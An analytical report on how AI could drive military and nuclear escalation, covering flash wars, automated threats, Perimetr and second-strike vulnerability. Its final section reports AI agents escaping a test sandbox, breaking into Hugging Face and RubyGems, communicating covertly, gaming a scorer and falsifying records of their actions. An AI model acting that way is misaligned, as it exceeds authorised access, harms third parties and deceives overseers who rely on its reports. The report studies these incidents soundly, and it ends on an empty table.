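CNAS (2021), a Washington research organisation, notes that Chinese scholars call combat too fast for human control a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar". CNAS warns that people might lose control over escalation and find it harder to end a war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term "flash wars", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010.

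Four conditions must hold for such an exchange to end in catastrophe, and each could fail.

| Condition | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Both sides have delegated authority to machines | One side requires a person to approve every response |
| The responses are coupled, so each provokes one at least as strong | One side's rules call for a weaker response, or none |
| Nothing pauses the exchange | The systems hold fire after a set number of shots |
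| Leaders follow events instead of halting them | A leader accepts the loss and orders a stop |

How strong each response is relative to the one before matters as much as speed. Suppose each response is 20% stronger than the last. After ten responses, the violence is about six times as strong as at the start. Machines that respond within ten seconds would reach that level in under two minutes, leaving no chance to intervene, while staffs that take six hours over each response would need two and a half days. But if each response is 20% weaker than the last, the tenth is only about a tenth as strong as the original incident, however fast the machines respond.

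### What happened in RAND's game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, reports the best-known wargame on this pathway. In the game, the United States and its allies faced China in a future crisis in East Asia. Both sides had AI and autonomous systems, whose speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is worrying because it gives a government a reason to reduce human control at the tensest point of a crisis. The signal may also fail, since a rival cannot see a software setting and may learn of it only when the system fires. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. If so, automation could strengthen the coupling as well as speed it up, because a system that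 misses a conciliatory move will respond as if nothing had changed.

The game supports the claim that fast interaction can happen, but it cannot show how often, and Wong and colleagues call their report exploratory. To isolate the effect of automation, they would have needed to run the same crisis many times with human-operated forces and compare the results. More recent simulations, such as Payne's games between language models, have mostly tested what a model chooses on its turn rather than what happens when there is no time between turns.

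### A ship's gun and a stock market

In one real case, a defensive move by one ship set off another ship's automatic weapon. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles at a group of American and British warships. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and several rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

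The incident ended there because the Missouri had no system set to fire back at the Jarrett, so the case shows only one automatic reaction, not a chain of them. The ships were also on the same side. If a rival's ship had fired those rounds, the Missouri's crew would have had good reason to think the attack was deliberate.

Financial markets offer an example of a longer chain. On 6 May 2010 automated trading caused American share prices to collapse and recover within about half an hour. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) puts the temporary loss at around one trillion dollars. A joint reconstruction published that September by the main American market regulators centres on the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

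| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | An investment firm's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It matched its pace to trading volume and ignored the price |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed trading programs that had bought the contracts started selling them too. The price fell by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The high-speed programs traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by another 1.7% |
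| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software halted E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed. The price steadied and then began to rise |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares were back near their earlier prices |

As the programs passed contracts back and forth, trading volume rose, which made the original program sell faster. Each program was following its own rules, and nobody had designed how they would interact. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, may also have exploited those rules. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to charges that included misleading other traders with large orders he meant to cancel, though researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. A third party that wanted to start a war between two states could try something similar with false radar signals.

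Encouragingly, a five-second pause was enough to reverse the fall in the E-mini price, but it covered only that contract. Many individual shares kept falling, and some briefly traded for a penny. A military pause that covered ships but not aircraft or cyber operations might likewise let escalation continue in the areas it left out.

Markets differ from war in several ways, most of which make war look more dangerous. War has no third party that can stop both sides, as the exchange could because buyers and sellers had accepted its authority. The exchanges also later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Finally, low share prices attract buyers, who push the price back up, and damage to a fleet sets off no similar correction.

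A chain of physical attacks would leave more time to intervene than the flash crash did, because trading programs can respond in thousandths of a second, while ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move and run out of missiles. Cyberattacks would leave less time than physical attacks.

The evidence is strongest for delegated authority, which is documented for weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. The experimental evidence for coupling between rival forces is weak because it comes from RAND's game, which did not isolate the effect of automation. In the flash crash, automated systems reinforced each other's actions, but this happened in a market, not between armed forces. The claim that an exchange between automated forces would continue until nuclear weapons were used is speculative.

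### Threats that a computer would carry out

Leaders might delegate authority to machines to make their threats more believable, as well as for speed. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer can be programmed to carry it out anyway.

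Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and Members of Parliament (an earlier version of the work appeared as *Out of the Loop Again*). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its troops there. Some participants read that President Putin would make the final decision, while others read that AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. All participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

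The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat. More of them also strongly opposed crossing Putin's line (20%, compared with 10.9%). Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Contrary to expectations, the automated threat did not significantly increase support for military spending.

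A second study, with about 1,060 people, removed the statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. The third study used this milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament, each of whom read both versions of the threat. Showing everyone both versions gets more data from a small sample, but it also lets participants guess what the researchers are comparing. Schwartz and Horowitz find some support for their theory in all three studies, though they call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

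The result supports the claim that automation can make a threat more believable, at least when intelligence agencies vouch for it. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was switched on and had no hidden override. The experiment also measures only whether people back down, and a threat that makes them more likely to do so can still make war more likely. For example, if Putin would carry out an ordinary threat one time in ten, and NATO has a 47% chance of crossing the line, the risk of nuclear use is 4.7%. If an automated threat lowers NATO's chance of crossing to 42%, but the computer always carries out the threat, the risk is 42%, before counting false alarms.

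### What Perimetr was for

The Soviet Union built the closest real equivalent, Perimetr, but its purpose seems to have been quite different. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Rockets would then fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

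Historians broadly agree that the system entered service in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it still existed and was on duty. It is less clear how much the officers in the bunker could decide for themselves, and the accounts by Geist and Lohn and by Maas and colleagues differ on this. Outsiders also do not know when Russia would activate the system, or whether Russia has since automated more of it.

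Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimetr, told Wired magazine in 2009 that it was meant to restrain leaders who might fire on an uncertain warning. A leader who believes that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether the missiles are real. With the illustrative figures used earlier for a severe crisis, about one alarm in eleven would be false, and a leader who waited for an actual explosion would never fire on a false one. Perimetr's sensors also detected explosions on the ground, so sunlight on clouds could not have set it off as it did the warning satellite in 1983.

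The secrecy around Perimetr fits Yarynich's account. Moscow did not announce the system, so it could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it, but it could still reassure Soviet leaders. Nobody has shown that it did, and the 1983 alarm cannot test this because Perimetr entered service later. Yarynich's argument also leaves out the danger that, in a conventional war, an attack on Russian communications could meet one of the system's conditions even if the attacker did not intend to start a nuclear war. The sensors and the officers in the bunker would then be the remaining safeguards.

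War on the Rocks cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter a nuclear attack. The ChinaTalk interview includes the opposite argument, that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. The American case is weaker while US missile submarines can hide at sea, because their missiles do not depend on a decision within minutes.

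### Losing a drone instead of a crew

A clash between machines may be a smaller step towards war than one that kills people, a difference that matters because the pessimistic argument treats each clash as a step towards war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate, and that it made a big difference that the drone had no one on board. When a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor that December, the United States bombed the militia it blamed and, a week after the attack, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Other events contributed, including an assault on the American embassy in Baghdad, so the contrast is only suggestive.

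Experiments support the same conclusion. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which national security professionals faced the same crisis, except that the aircraft shot down was a drone in some games and had a crew in others. Teams that lost a drone retaliated less. His survey experiments supported this result.

This is good evidence that one lost drone provokes less than one lost crew. But replacing crews with drones may not make war less likely, because states may send drones where they would not risk people, and rivals may shoot them down more readily. If a state retaliates after 40% of crewed losses but only 10% of drone losses, for example, drones reduce retaliation only if rivals shoot down fewer than four times as many drones as they would crewed aircraft. RAND also concluded from its game that crewed systems may be better than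 drones at deterring an attack.

Most of the drones in these cases also had human pilots on the ground. The fast-interaction pathway depends on removing the human decision, which is a separate change from removing the crew. An uncrewed aircraft that fires only on a pilot's order might well calm a crisis, and a crewed ship could make one worse if its guns fire automatically.

Automation can also give leaders more time to decide whether to escalate, though they may still choose to. Israel's Iron Dome system tracks incoming rockets, calculates which will land in populated areas and intercepts those. During eight days of fighting with Hamas in November 2012, Israel called up reservists but did not invade Gaza. Many Israeli officials credited Iron Dome, because fewer deaths meant less public pressure to send troops. Israel had the same protection in the summer of 2014 but did invade, partly to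 destroy tunnels, which Iron Dome could not defend against.

Trump's decision in 2019 is also evidence about the fourth condition, that leaders follow events instead of halting them. He had hours to think and decided to stop. There is no public case in which a leader had to decide after a two-minute exchange between machines had already killed a ship's crew.

### Varying authority, speed and pauses

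Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council believes China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its adversaries. He told VOA (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*) that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking. Armed forces could build and test such scenarios now.

In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop wargame so that small American and Russian units could fight with remotely operated or fully autonomous vehicles. They studied how well the vehicles would perform, but the same approach could measure escalation if the organisers changed one thing at a time.

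| What to vary | Settings | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Machine authority | A person approves each response; a person can veto it; nobody can intervene | Strength of each response compared with the one before |
| Response time | Ten seconds; ten minutes | Number of exchanges before a leader hears of the first |
| Pause | None; a hold after the third exchange | Whether leaders stop the fighting; losses suffered during the hold |
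| First incident | A real attack; a fault | How often each side tells them apart |

Organisers could easily run the opening minutes thousands of times with software on both sides. They would need human teams only once leaders learn of the fighting. The rival's rules are secret, so the organisers should try many versions, including aggressive ones. If responses fade under nearly all of them, the fast-interaction pathway is weak. If responses grow when machines have authority and fade when people approve each step, automation is the cause.

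The exercises would also test a pause, which would require automated systems to wait for a person before they attack the ship or base that launched a missile. Automated guns would have to remain free to shoot at incoming missiles, because an anti-ship missile flying at the speed of sound travels about 20 kilometres in a minute. The pause would break the coupling where it is most dangerous, and a state could adopt it alone, without trusting a rival. But the launcher might fire again during the wait, and the exercises would show how often that happens.

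Two rivals could also agree on rules, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. They promised that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other, and their navies met regularly to review incidents. A version for automated systems could ban practice attack runs near a rival's uncrewed vessels. Each side could observe a breach of that ban, but neither could verify a promise about the other's software.

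### The US-China incident channel

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which nearly match, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify a call, or what each side would disclose.

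The channel was still only a plan in November. On the 10th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the 19th, Trump promised "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. By the end of November, neither government had announced that the channel was working.

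In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

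A channel built around civilian AI companies might not help when two navies' drones start shooting at each other. A memorandum on crisis communications between the US and Chinese armed forces, another result of the September summit, may matter more in that case. China's Foreign Ministry said the two countries would sign it, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

Either line works only if someone answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and Beijing refused. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy urge the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need to. Monthly test calls would be an easy way to start, and the time each side took to answer would be a useful measure. Even a prompt answer takes minutes, so a line helps only if automated systems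 pause long enough for the call.

Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. China's public account is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control.

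The word "major" is a particular problem for this pathway. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the governments have not yet decided which operations count as major. A fast exchange could consist entirely of minor ones, such as a jammed radar, a lost drone and a shot at the vessel that launched it. Both countries could keep their promise at every step and still end up in a battle that neither leader had ordered.

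## Testing whether AI endangers second-strike forces

On the first-strike fear pathway, by contrast, people make every decision. One state uses AI to hunt for a rival's missile submarines and mobile missile launchers. The rival comes to fear that a surprise attack could destroy all of these weapons. It may then scatter its forces, let lower-ranking officers launch, adopt launch on warning or, in the worst case, attack first.

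Attacking first would usually be a poor choice for the weaker state, because its enemy would still have plenty of weapons to retaliate with. Catastrophe is more likely to start with a force on high alert reacting to a false alarm. Scattering launchers makes them harder to hit, but the other side may take it as preparation for war.

Researchers need to test separately whether AI enables a state to destroy a rival's second-strike force and whether the rival believes it does. Only the belief is necessary for this pathway, since a state that could secretly track every enemy submarine would not frighten its rival. The capability still matters, because the rival may learn of it and because a state that could disarm its rival might be tempted to try.

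### From detection to interception

| Step | What AI can add | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick faint signals out of noisy data | Range of the sensors; physics of sound and radar |
| Identify | Tell launchers from trucks and decoys | Few examples of launchers hidden as they would be in war |
| Track continuously | Combine data from many sensors; predict routes | Gaps in satellite coverage; battery life and communications of underwater drones |
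| Strike all targets at once | Assign weapons and update their aim | Flight time; number of weapons |
| Intercept survivors' missiles | Tell warheads from decoys; predict flight paths | Number, cost and speed of interceptors |

At sea, sensors are the main obstacle to finding submarines. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen, and nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that better software cannot fully make up for quieter submarines and noisier oceans, because tuning it to catch fainter sounds also produces more false alarms. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that of the technologies that might expose submarines, only AI that processes passive sonar improves detection, and calls the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

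A missile submarine's safety also depends on where it patrols. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones stay mostly in "bastions", waters near home that ships, aircraft and mines protect. The main threat to them is American attack submarines, which numbered 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Stefanick expects new sensors to help defenders more than hunters, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near its own coast.

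AI can help more with finding launchers on land. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more satellite and other data than its analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides images for training software. But according to War on the Rocks, Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson think there are too few such images compared with images of ordinary trucks. Parade images also don't show what a launcher looks like under netting in a forest.

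Finding a launcher is only useful if a weapon arrives before the launcher moves. At 60 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was found after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one nuclear warhead wrecks launchers across 30 square kilometres, the attacker needs more than 90 warheads for that single target. With a delay of ten minutes, the attacker needs about ten. AI could reduce the number by predicting which road the crew will take, but it can't shorten the missile's flight time. In ChinaTalk, Vaddi describes another option, conventional weapons that already circle nearby and strike on command. They would avoid most of the delay if they could survive the enemy's air defences.

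Wartime hunts for mobile missile launchers have gone badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles and related targets, but a survey commissioned by the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors have improved greatly since then, so the recent war with Iran could provide a better test if the Pentagon published how many launchers its forces found, how many they destroyed and how many were decoys.

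Shooting down the missiles that surviving forces launch is even harder, because they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

An attacker could also try to prevent the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. Winter-Levy regards cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications networks as the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker do this, but the attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery. Even if the attack blocked the order, the country might still retaliate. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country, and Russia has Perimetr, a system designed to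 transmit launch orders if a nuclear attack disables its leadership.

### What a 95% success rate leaves

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Even a 95% chance would require, for example, a 99% success rate at each of detecting, identifying and tracking a launcher, and 98% at striking it. On average, five launchers would survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%.

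| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 35% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

The last column shows why small arsenals are more vulnerable. Britain is an extreme case because it has nuclear weapons only on submarines and normally keeps just one or two of these at sea. If only one were at sea, an enemy with a 95% chance of finding and sinking it, and the ability to destroy the others in port, would have a 95% chance of disarming Britain. To disarm a state with many launchers as well as submarines, an attacker must destroy all of them at once. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could ruin the attack.

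The calculation assumes that failures are unrelated, which they probably would not be. Suppose that nine times out of ten everything works and each launcher has a 99.9% chance of being hit. The tenth time, a new type of netting fools the recognition software and the chance falls to 51%. The average chance of a hit is still 95%, and the average number of survivors is still five. But the chance that no launcher survives rises from 0.6% to about 81%, and there is a one in ten chance that about 49 survive.

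Shared errors can therefore make a perfect strike much more likely than the simple calculation suggests, but they also make a disastrous failure possible. They are particularly dangerous for an attacker that has measured a 99.9% success rate in trials without the netting. The attacker would put its chance of a perfect strike at 90%, but the rival could easily keep the netting hidden until a war.

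Decoys have a simpler effect. Suppose the defender adds 400 dummy launchers that the attacker cannot tell from the 100 real ones, and the attacker has enough weapons for 200 targets. It would aim at about 40 real launchers and destroy 38 of them, leaving 62. If the attacker used AI that correctly picked out 95 of the real launchers and mistook 80 dummies for real ones, it could target all 175. Only about ten real launchers would then survive, far fewer than 62, but the attack would still have failed to destroy the whole force.

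Missile defence could partly make up for such failures. If each launcher has a 5% chance of surviving to fire one missile, and interceptors stop 80% of those missiles, each launcher has a 1% chance of getting a missile through. The interceptors raise the chance that none of the 100 launchers gets a missile through from 0.6% to 37%. This assumes that each missile carries one warhead and no decoys, and that failures are independent. A rival would have reason to worry about better tracking and better interceptors together, even if neither looked decisive alone.

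The claim that AI would let a state destroy the whole second-strike force of a large nuclear power is speculative.

### Whether hiding can keep up with finding

The worry is older than modern AI. In a 2017 article, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that a "new era of counterforce" had begun. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. States protect these weapons mainly by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, and by hiding them. Lieber and Press thought that more accurate missiles were defeating hardening and that better sensors were defeating hiding. They also found that accuracy would allow the use of smaller warheads with little fallout. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, uses this finding to argue that an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make a leader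 less reluctant to order it.

Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND study, expects deception to improve as well. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine". For example, a state can test its camouflage against recognition software and keep whatever the software fails to recognise. MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, finds that simple changes in how crews operate can keep mobile missiles survivable today, even against a combination of sensors that includes radar satellites.

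In a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider whether AI will end mutual assured destruction, the situation in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. They think deterrence will probably survive, mainly because an attacker must be nearly certain of destroying every part of an arsenal, while a defender only has to create doubt. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons. Both make an exception for a sudden leap in AI that leaves rivals no time to respond.

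Other experts are less confident. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) concluded that the advantages of missile submarines were likely to "evaporate" over 30 years, whereas Sanchez considers a threat to them highly unlikely in the coming decades. The two former officials in the ChinaTalk interview also disagree. McGuire thinks the United States cannot count on hiding such large vessels for even the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think transparent oceans are close, but says that even a 10% increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its weapons.

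Much of the disagreement is about time and money. The first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a defender on that timetable might never catch up with AI-accelerated research. But a defender can deploy netting and dummy launchers in weeks or months. The attacker may be slower if it has to launch hundreds of satellites or deploy drones across an ocean, and its rivals would know about many of the satellites in advance.

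Pimpale expects AI to cut the attacker's costs tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make large fleets of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors affordable. His own figures do not quite support this. In the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, research and overheads make up between about half and 70% of spending. Removing those costs entirely would make rockets only two to three times cheaper, so a tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by at least two thirds. In his missile defence example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so a tenfold cut would only make their costs equal. To reach his interceptor price of $100,000, costs would have to fall a hundredfold, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

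Cold War history is also somewhat reassuring. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines during parts of the 1960s to 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The United States did not use this advantage to attack. It was also never nearly certain it could destroy the rest of the Soviet arsenal, as an attack would have required.

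### What rivals appear to believe

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 Tsinghua University paper that described China and Russia as increasingly worried that technology for tracking mobile launchers would, once mature, threaten their ability to retaliate. The 2018 paper is direct evidence of concern about AI among Chinese scholars, who do not set nuclear policy, and only second-hand evidence about Russia.

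The same fear existed in China before modern AI. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) asked whether a proposed American network of radar satellites could follow China's DF-31 missiles. Li doubted it could track them persistently, but concluded that the launchers' survival in a nuclear attack was "not guaranteed" given the size of the American arsenal.

China's forces have changed since then. In 2021 satellite images revealed about 300 new missile silos, and the United States believes China may be moving towards launch on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate "before the enemy's nuclear weapons land". However, Su and colleagues write that AI has not yet been directly associated with these early-warning efforts.

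One way to separate the possible causes is to look at what a state buys, because different threats call for different defences:

- Against missile defence, a state needs more warheads, decoys that fly with them, or weapons that avoid the interceptors altogether.
- Against precise conventional weapons, it needs deeper bunkers and better air defences.
- Against AI tracking, it needs netting, dummy launchers, less predictable movements and better protection for its submarines.

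By this test, Russia's best-documented fear is missile defence. In 2018 President Putin presented Poseidon and other new weapons as a response to America's withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. Russia's 2020 statement of nuclear policy lists missile defences, precise conventional weapons and attack drones among the dangers it faces, but not AI. China's silos are harder to interpret. Satellites can easily find them, so they would be an odd response to better tracking. But they force an attacker to use many warheads, and they suit a policy of launch on warning.

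These causes are hard to separate in South Asia. Su and colleagues report that Pakistan developed missiles with several warheads partly because of India's missile defences, which incorporate AI. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The missile's speed and the short distance left so little time, and would have done so with older guidance too.

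Americans worry too, even though their submarines are the hardest to find. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed road-mobile missiles as a backup in case AI and advanced sensors expose the submarines. The United States has not adopted the idea.

Some experts believe AI could threaten second-strike forces, but the claim that a government has raised its alert level or delegated launch authority because of a rival's AI remains speculative. Fear of a first strike has changed military behaviour without AI. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Historians still dispute how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack.

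If insecure nuclear states find automation more tempting, as Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reassuring them could reduce the danger on several pathways. But Vaddi points out that the United States would want to keep its lead in finding submarines in case of a nuclear war, which limits how much reassurance it would offer.

### Hide-and-seek trials and other signs

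An army could test part of the capability claim cheaply. It would drive twenty trucks the size of missile launchers around a large training area for a month while another team tried to follow them with satellites and drones. It would then repeat the trial so that AI was used by only the seekers, only the hiders, both teams and neither. If AI helped the seekers much more than the hiders, Geist's argument would look weaker.

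The most useful measure would be how often the seekers knew where all twenty trucks were at once. If they could locate each truck 95% of the time, and misses were independent, they would know where all twenty were only 36% of the time. To support a claim that they could locate each truck 99.9% of the time, they would need about 3,000 independent checks without a miss. Even then, the trial could not include the tricks that a real rival was saving for war.

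| Claim | What would strengthen it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives the capability | A navy follows a quiet submarine across the open ocean for weeks; seekers keep every truck in view despite decoys | More data stops improving the results; cheap decoys fool updated software |
| A rival believes it does | Its doctrine or budget names AI tracking as a threat; it buys many dummy launchers | Its officials keep citing missile defence and precise weapons; its patrols and launcher movements stay the same |
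| The belief makes it act dangerously | It loads warheads in peacetime or delegates launch authority soon after learning of a rival's AI | The same changes began earlier, or appear equally in states whose rivals lack such AI |

Researchers will probably see only some of the results. A government would have good reason to publish if its hiders won, because a rival that expects its attack to fail is less likely to launch one. If its seekers won, it would probably keep quiet to protect its advantage. Its rivals can work this out too, so they may take silence as a sign that it can find their forces.

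## Testing whether an AI system could escape its operators' control

On the loss-of-control pathway, the AI system itself sets off the violence. Four conditions have to hold before this ends in catastrophe:

1. A system acts outside the scope its operators authorised.
2. It does so on a military network.
3. It gains the means to cause large-scale harm.
4. People cannot stop it in time.

Evidence for unauthorised action used to come mostly from laboratory tests, but in 2026 AI agents broke into real companies.

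### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped that environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

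OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

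The evidence about the agents' motives comes mainly from the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Many of them had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and the attack grew out of their attempts to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test. The agents assumed the scorer would run a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built. If the check did not exist, they could have cheated successfully before they attacked anyone.

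Fortune's conclusion that the AI did not know it was hacking now looks doubtful. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues, however, found agents that joined the attack even though they had recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

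Being scored on a goal it could not reach was enough to make an agent behave this way, without any hostility towards people. A military could create the same situation by accident. For example, if a commander orders an agent to find ten missile launchers in an area that contains only eight, the agent might invent two or search networks it has no permission to enter.

The investigation had limits. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Fortune (2026) gives those dates as 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues say the period began on 26 June but they saw almost nothing from before 7 July. The researchers took no payment, but they accepted free use of AI models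 worth roughly $400,000. They also say they worried that their work might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. These limits cast more doubt on the exact counts than on the main finding that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI has confirmed despite having the most reason to dispute it.

### Other breaches and simulated ones

Other companies had similar incidents. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic's agents hacked four organisations and Meta's hacked one. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of the Anthropic breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

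Researchers outside OpenAI also found that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a code repository that much of the software industry uses. They said the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed the incident but called the agents' actions "benign". Security researchers have alleged attacks on more than two dozen other sites, but OpenAI had not confirmed these attacks when The Nation published its article.

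The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested for the same behaviour in a simulation. The Next Web reported in September that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so neither rate applies to the public product.

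| Agents | What they reached | Real or simulated | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
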